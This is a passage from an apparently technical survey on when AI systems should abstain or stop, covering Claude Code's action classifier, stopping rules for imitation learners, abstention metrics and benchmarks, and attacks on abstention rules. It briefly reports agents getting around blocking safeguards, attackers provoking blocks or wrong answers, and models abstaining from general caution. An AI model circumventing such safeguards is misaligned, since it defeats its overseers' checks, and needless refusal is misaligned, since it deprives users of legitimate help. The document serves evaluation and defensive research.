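Refusing to answer a question usually leaves things as they were, but an agent that stops partway through a task may leave them worse. For example, if it has withdrawn money from one account but not yet paid it into another, either finishing or never starting would have been better.

Claude Code's classifier avoids some of these problems by blocking single actions instead of whole tasks. The classifier returns a reason for each block, and the agent tries a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process, even if the task is unfinished. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions on average. An attacker who can provoke blocks could stop the agent much sooner, perhaps at a point where stopping does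 harm.

An agent that is allowed to look for another way may get around the rule instead of respecting it. Anthropic instructs its agent not to do this. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Tests of refusal by agents can overlook whether an agent stops at the right time once it has started a task. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives agents a dedicated tool for refusing unsafe tasks. Its scoring instructions require an agent to refuse a harmful task immediately and never to refuse a harmless one, even if errors prevent the agent from finishing it. This measures only whether agents start the right tasks.

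Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, address the timing directly, for systems that learn by imitating an expert. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has learned only on dry roads and then meets a blizzard. The learner has recordings of the expert's actions in the training conditions. In the new conditions, it has seen which situations the expert passes through, but not what the expert does in them. Their algorithm extends Rejectron from single inputs to sequences of actions:

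1. Keep every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that matches all the recorded actions, and pick one of them to control the system.
2. Use the observations from the new conditions to choose a small group of the other policies as validators.
3. Continue as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The expert's policy is among those kept in step 1, so the aim is to stop before the acting policy disagrees with it. A small group of validators is enough. If 99 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the challenger disagrees before all the validators at most 1% of the time. A standard theorem from game theory extends this to any fixed challenger, including the unknown expert. The number of validators doesn't depend on how long the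 task lasts.

Goel and colleagues prove that the learner rarely stops under the training conditions and that, until it stops, it does almost as well as the expert. The second guarantee has a gap, because a car that drives to the edge of a cliff and stops there has done nothing wrong so far. They therefore also bound the difference between a journey in which the expert takes over when the learner stops and one in which the expert drives all the way. This bound covers the harm from handing over in a hopeless position.

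For experts who sometimes vary their actions, halving that bound may take 32 times as many recorded demonstrations. The bound also assumes that the expert can take over instantly, at no cost.

### When there is no safe default

Stopping is the right choice only if it is expected to do less harm than continuing. Designers can often order the steps of a task so that this is true for most of the task. An agent that moves a database can copy the data, check the copy, switch to it and only then delete the original. If it stops before the deletion, the data is still there. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help people save their attention for steps like the deletion.

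Some systems have no such point. A plane in flight can't stop, and leaving its controls alone still affects how it flies. For these systems, ⊥ is another action with consequences, so the limits on systems that must always answer apply again.

Handing over to a person works only if the system can keep things safe until the person is ready. If a driver needs ten seconds to take control of a car traveling at 30 meters per second, the car must first drive 300 meters safely by itself, in the same conditions that triggered the handover.

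## How should an abstention policy be evaluated?

An evaluation has to report coverage and selective risk together, because either is easy to perfect alone. A system that always refuses is never wrong, and one that answers every input has full coverage.

Combining accuracy on answered questions and the share of questions answered into a single score doesn't show how well a model decides when to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives right answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model decides better, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered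 only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve avoids this problem by giving the selective risk at every level of coverage. To draw one, sort a system's answers from most to least confident, then calculate the error rate among the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and happen to produce the same ten confidence scores:

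| Confidence | Coverage | Model 1's answer | Model 1's selective risk | Model 2's answer | Model 2's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | right | 0% | wrong | 100% |
| 0.96 | 20% | right | 0% | right | 50% |
| 0.92 | 30% | right | 0% | right | 33% |
| 0.88 | 40% | wrong | 25% | right | 25% |
| 0.83 | 50% | wrong | 40% | right | 20% |
| 0.77 | 60% | right | 33% | right | 17% |
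| 0.70 | 70% | wrong | 43% | right | 14% |
| 0.62 | 80% | wrong | 50% | right | 13% |
| 0.54 | 90% | right | 44% | wrong | 22% |
| 0.41 | 100% | right | 40% | wrong | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.9, Model 1 answers three questions and gets them all right. With a threshold of 0.6, it answers eight and gets half of them wrong.

The usual summary is the area under this curve, or AURC. For a finite test, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it as the average of the selective risks:

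AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most confident answers. Lower is better. Model 1 has an AURC of 0.276 and Model 2 has 0.324.

Researchers calculate the area in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides by a slightly narrower range of coverage, which raises the values a little. It also warns that pooling the results of several test rounds can give quite a different AURC from averaging the rounds. AURC values from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

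### What is wrong with AURC?

Model 1 has the better AURC, but Model 2 gets seven answers right instead of six, and its confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer from Model 2 has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 58% for Model 1.

Model 2's AURC is poor because of a single confident mistake, which is among the answers at every level of coverage and contributes 0.293 of the total 0.324. The mistake ranked last by confidence contributes 0.01.

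Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in real data in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another, but a worse AURC. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and four confident ones produced the peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage. The confidently misclassified images were highly ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test data.

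One attempted repair adjusts for the fact that less accurate models tend to have a higher AURC. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses this normalized version:

NAURC = (AURC − best possible AURC) / (AURC for a random order − best possible AURC).

The best possible AURC is what the model would get if it ranked all its right answers above its wrong ones. NAURC is 0 for this perfect order and 1 on average for a random one. But NAURC still gives too much weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. Model 1 scores 0.57 and Model 2 scores 1.10, which is worse than a random order, even though Model 2's right answers usually have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

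Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of errors by all questions instead of by the answered ones. They call the area under the resulting curve AUGRC. It is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, averaged over every level of coverage. A mistake in first place now counts ten times as much as one in tenth place, instead of 29 times. Model 1's AUGRC is 0.20 and Model 2's is 0.13, so Model 2 comes out ahead. For a large test with accuracy a, and with A as the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one,

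AUGRC = (1 − A)·a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

Raising either A or a always lowers AUGRC. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

Both areas average over thresholds that nobody may use. They suit comparisons between methods, but an organization about to deploy a system at 95% coverage should look at the selective risk at that coverage. Traub and colleagues likewise recommend judging a specific application at its chosen threshold.

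### Matched coverage

Some language models learn during training when to say "I don't know". Such a model has one fixed coverage (the share of questions it answers), so it gives a single point instead of a curve. To compare it fairly with a confidence filter, Zhang and colleagues adjust the filter's threshold until both systems have the same coverage.

Lower selective risk doesn't prove better abstention, even at matched coverage. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A filter withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong, so 16 of the remaining 70 are wrong, or 23%. A second version of the model, trained to abstain, also declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original model got wrong. It abstains no better than the filter, but the training has also taught it to answer four more questions correctly, so only 12 of its 70 answers are wrong, or 17%.

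Zhang and colleagues reported in October 2026 that this is roughly what happens in practice. They studied TruthRL, a training method that awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Of the questions that TruthRL models declined, the original models had got 84.3% wrong. The figure was only 59.5% for a crude filter based on the probability a model gave to its own words, but 84.6% for a filter that sampled several answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning. Most of TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which it produced for all nine combinations of model and dataset.

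The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and added a filter afterwards. With their best filter, selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average than TruthRL's at the same coverage, but the filter did better on only one of the three models and slightly worse on the other two. All three were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions were short and factual, so the result may not extend to larger models or to refusing harmful requests. The filter's clearer advantage is that its threshold can be adjusted after training, whereas retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

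A system can also escalate the right number of cases but choose the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a small model decided whether to solve each mathematics problem itself or pass it to a stronger model. One version kept 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Never escalating would have been right 81.8% of the time. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning, made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

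### A score that includes the cost of errors

A deployed system needs one threshold, and choosing it requires a judgment about how bad errors are. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a score that makes this judgment explicit:

U = ((1 − t)C − tE) / N.

Here N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers, E the number of wrong answers, and t the confidence required before answering. Each correct answer scores 1 − t, each wrong answer loses t, and abstaining scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − t on average, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with t = 1 − c.

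Suppose system A answers 100 questions, with 80 right and 20 wrong. System B gets 65 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| Required confidence t | U for system A | U for system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 |

B gives 15 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones than A. If B is A with a filter, half of the 30 withheld answers were right, so withholding them is worthwhile only when t is above 0.5.

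A system that always abstains scores 0 at every t, which gives the score a useful baseline. Above t = 0.8, A scores below 0. Terven and colleagues found that a real model can easily do so too. They told the language model Qwen3-14B the required confidence and let it decide whether to answer each trivia question. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, it answered 79.4% of the questions on average and got 42.9% of its answers wrong, for an average U of −0.14.

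Automatic grading can distort any of these scores. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer after minor clean-up. A person, using labels proposed by ChatGPT, reviewed 62 responses that this method had marked wrong and found that 40 were right. These responses were not a random sample, so the grading's overall error rate may be quite different. Evaluators should still do a check like this before concluding that a system makes confident mistakes.

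### Do tests teach models to guess?

Most tests of language models in effect set t to 0. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this grading reinforces guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, A would score 80% and B 65%, although A makes four times as many errors.

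Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. This scoring rule is U on a different scale, so it ranks systems in the same order. Stating t matters because without it, only a model that is always right can be best for every possible penalty. Kalai and colleagues also want existing benchmarks to adopt the penalty, since a separate test of honesty would have little influence if the main leaderboards kept rewarding guesses.

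Their proof shows only that guessing is the best strategy for someone who wants a high score. Experiments are needed to show whether grading makes models guess, and Terven and colleagues provide some evidence. In an earlier round of work, they trained three models in two ways, either rewarding only right answers or also penalizing wrong ones. On two sets of questions, the penalty raised U by 0.13 to 0.45, as expected, since U penalizes errors in the same way as the training did. But U was still below zero in five of the six results with the penalty, so better incentives alone did not teach these models when to abstain.

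### How well do current models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential information, such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which can't be answered without the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Asking for the missing information or pointing out the false premise also counts as abstaining.

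Larger models in the same family did almost no better than smaller ones, and training models to reason at length cut abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing information, sometimes after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

Recall alone is not enough to evaluate an abstention policy, because a model that always abstains scores 100%. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the benchmark also contains answerable questions, which help identify such a model. This works only if the evaluation also counts abstentions on those questions.

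The models in that study are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In October 2026, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tested 20 recent models on 7,500 answerable questions and 7,500 from AbstentionBench that call for abstention. They also compared four models with extended reasoning on and off. These are three of them:

| Model | Extended reasoning | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | UtilityAUC |
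|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | off | 61.32% | 78.53% | 0.6991 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | high | 76.59% | 62.52% | 0.7317 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | off | 67.79% | 84.88% | 0.7678 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | on | 75.05% | 76.36% | 0.7666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | off | 60.49% | 82.07% | 0.7477 |
| MiMo V2.5 | on | 73.67% | 57.61% | 0.6908 |

Reasoning made all four models better at answering and worse at abstaining. The last column combines the two in a score from 0 to 1, in which each question has its own penalty L for a wrong answer. A right answer or a justified abstention earns 1 point, and a needless abstention loses 2. A model should answer an answerable question only if its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1), which is 50% when L = 5 and 86% when L = 20. Varying the threshold by question fits real use better than using a single one. But the values of L are rough, because they come from language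 models' judgments of which errors would be most and least serious.

The even split between answerable and unanswerable questions also affects the ranking. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.97% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 62.44% of the unanswerable ones. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash were 61.72% and 91.88%. On the benchmark's mix, Gemini responds correctly more often, by 77% to 69%. If only 10% of questions were unanswerable, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead by 74% to 65%. With all errors weighted equally, the two would tie if about 31% of questions were unanswerable.

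Reasoning also reduced abstention when models gave instructions to robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 image-instruction pairs that called for abstention, such as requests involving an object that wasn't there. The best model abstained on 39.0% of them, and models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

Frequent abstention doesn't show that a model can detect when it can't answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. When the right option was present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63.0%, with ChatGPT Astra highest. Replacing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to be general caution. Some of these abstentions may still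 have been sensible, because abstaining is reasonable when a model can't identify the right answer, whether or not that answer is listed.

### A test of content moderators

Confidence can also help decide which posts or requests a person should review. The *Safety-Flag* benchmark (Hu, September 2026) had six open-weight models decide whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Hu then set aside the least confident half of the decisions, as if people would review them, and measured the errors in the rest.

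| Model | Wrong on all items | Wrong on the most confident half | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

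Selective risk fell for every model. Setting aside a random half would have left it unchanged on average, so the improvement came from the confidence scores. The reduction ranged from two thirds for Qwen2.5-32B to less than a quarter for OLMo-2-7B. Half of all content is far more than most services could review. The models tested are also older and fairly small.

The models were overconfident. Hu rescaled each model's scores to match how often it was right, which cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Rescaling kept the scores in the same order, so it did not change the curves or each model's selective risk at 50% coverage. It matters when a designer wants a threshold such as t = 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right.

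As with UtilityBench, the best choice depends on the mix of inputs. On a balanced test, OLMo-2-7B makes more than twice as many errors as Qwen2.5-32B. If only 1% of content is harmful, OLMo is wrong on about 10% of items and Qwen on about 18%, because OLMo rarely flags harmless content. But OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items, so its lower error rate would be a poor reason to choose it if a miss does serious damage.

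### A protocol for systems under attack

None of these tests involves an attacker who adapts to the abstention rule. A test for such attacks could work as follows:

1. Choose the threshold on separate data and fix it before the test begins.
2. Run the system on clean inputs from realistic traffic, and record how often it is right, wrong or abstains.
3. Attack it to obtain wrong answers that get past the abstention rule, and record the same three rates.
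4. Attack it again to provoke abstentions, and record the three rates once more.
5. Report what the attacker knew, how far each input could move and how many attempts the attacker had.

A made-up image classifier shows why the two attacks need separate rows:

| Inputs | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Altered to cause wrong answers | 20% | 6% | 74% |
| Altered to cause abstentions | 2% | 1% | 97% |

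If no stronger attacks exist, the classifier's robust accuracy is at least 89% by Tramèr's measure, which ignores abstentions that an attacker causes. Only the last row shows that an attacker can make the classifier abstain on almost every input.

*Attacks on the abstention rule.* Evaluators should search for inputs that the system answers wrongly without abstaining, as a real attacker would. Finding inputs that produce wrong answers and then checking how many the system abstains on is a weaker test. An attacker can measure how far the wrong answer's score exceeds the right answer's and how far the system's confidence exceeds the threshold, then try to raise whichever margin is smaller. The attack succeeds when both are positive. Carlini and Wagner defeated published detectors by including the detector in the attack in this way. To cause abstentions instead, an attacker only needs to push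 confidence below the threshold. If the system sends these cases to reviewers, evaluators should also measure the reviewers' decisions and delays while the extra cases arrive.

Every row of a results table should use the same threshold. A detector might wrongly reject 2% of clean inputs with a loose threshold and catch 95% of attacks with a strict one. Reporting those two figures together is misleading because they come from different settings, and no single system achieves both. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the test results is a milder version of the same mistake.

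An abstention policy needs to answer enough test questions to support a claim about its risk. At a threshold of 0.85, one of the filters that Terven and colleagues tested answered two of 2,000 trivia questions, both correctly. Its measured selective risk was 0%, but two correct answers are compatible with a true risk of up to 78% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 1% takes about 300 answers without an error. Even 300 is too few when the errors are harmful answers and an attacker can try repeatedly.

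Over-refusal benchmarks can't show how often ordinary users get refusals, so the tester also needs a random sample of real requests, with people checking both the refusals and a share of the answers. Harmful requests may be too rare in this sample to measure how often the policy answers them. The tester can measure that rate on a separate set of harmful requests, then weight it and the rate of wrongful refusals by how common harmful and harmless requests are in real traffic.

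### What do statistical guarantees promise?

*Conformal risk control* is a method that can choose an abstention threshold with a guaranteed limit on the probability that the next input gets a wrong answer. Abstaining counts as no error, so raising the threshold can only remove errors.

Suppose the designer has 999 labeled examples and wants this probability to be at most 5%. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the system gives wrong answers to no more than 49 of the examples. Adding one more error, in case the next input is also wrong, makes 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. In general, with n examples and a limit of α, the rule is

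(wrong answers among the examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The proof relies on *exchangeability*, meaning that the examples and the new input are equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose the threshold were set using all 1,000 inputs, at the lowest level that leaves at most 50 wrong answers. The new input is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of those errors would be at most 5%. The threshold the designer actually uses is at least as strict, so the same 5% limit applies. The argument works for any model and any confidence score, however poor.

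The guarantee limits the probability of releasing a wrong answer. As Terven and colleagues note about a related method, this is different from the error rate among released answers. If the system answers 20% of inputs and gives wrong answers to 5% of all inputs, a quarter of its answers are wrong. The 5% is also an average over all inputs, so the rate for a particular group of users can be much higher.

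Exchangeability can fail without any attacker. Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer to pick out Qwen3-14B's reliable answers and calibrated it on trivia questions. Their method has no conformal guarantee, but like conformal methods, it depends on new questions resembling the calibration questions. At t = 0.65, good calibration should keep the error rate among released answers to at most 35%. The rate was 16.2% on new trivia questions but 45.7% on questions from another dataset. At t = 0.85, where the limit should be 15%, the rate on the second dataset was 33.8%. Strict grading probably inflated these rates, since a review found correct answers marked wrong in both datasets.

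Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, the limit doesn't hold against an attacker, who can deliberately break exchangeability by finding one wrongly answered input and sending it repeatedly. A lower α makes such inputs rarer, but an attacker can still search for them.

A weaker guarantee holds if attacks make up at most a fraction q of the traffic and don't affect the examples or other users' inputs. In the worst case every attack causes a wrong answer, so the overall probability of a wrong answer is at most (1 − q)α + q. With α = 5% and q = 10%, that is 14.5%.

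The guarantee can also cover attackers who make small changes to ordinary inputs. The designer then counts an example as an error if any input within ε of it would get a wrong answer. The clean inputs are still exchangeable, so the same proof limits the chance that an attacker can turn the next one into an error. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists, so the designer needs a certified defense and would have to count every example without a certificate as an error.
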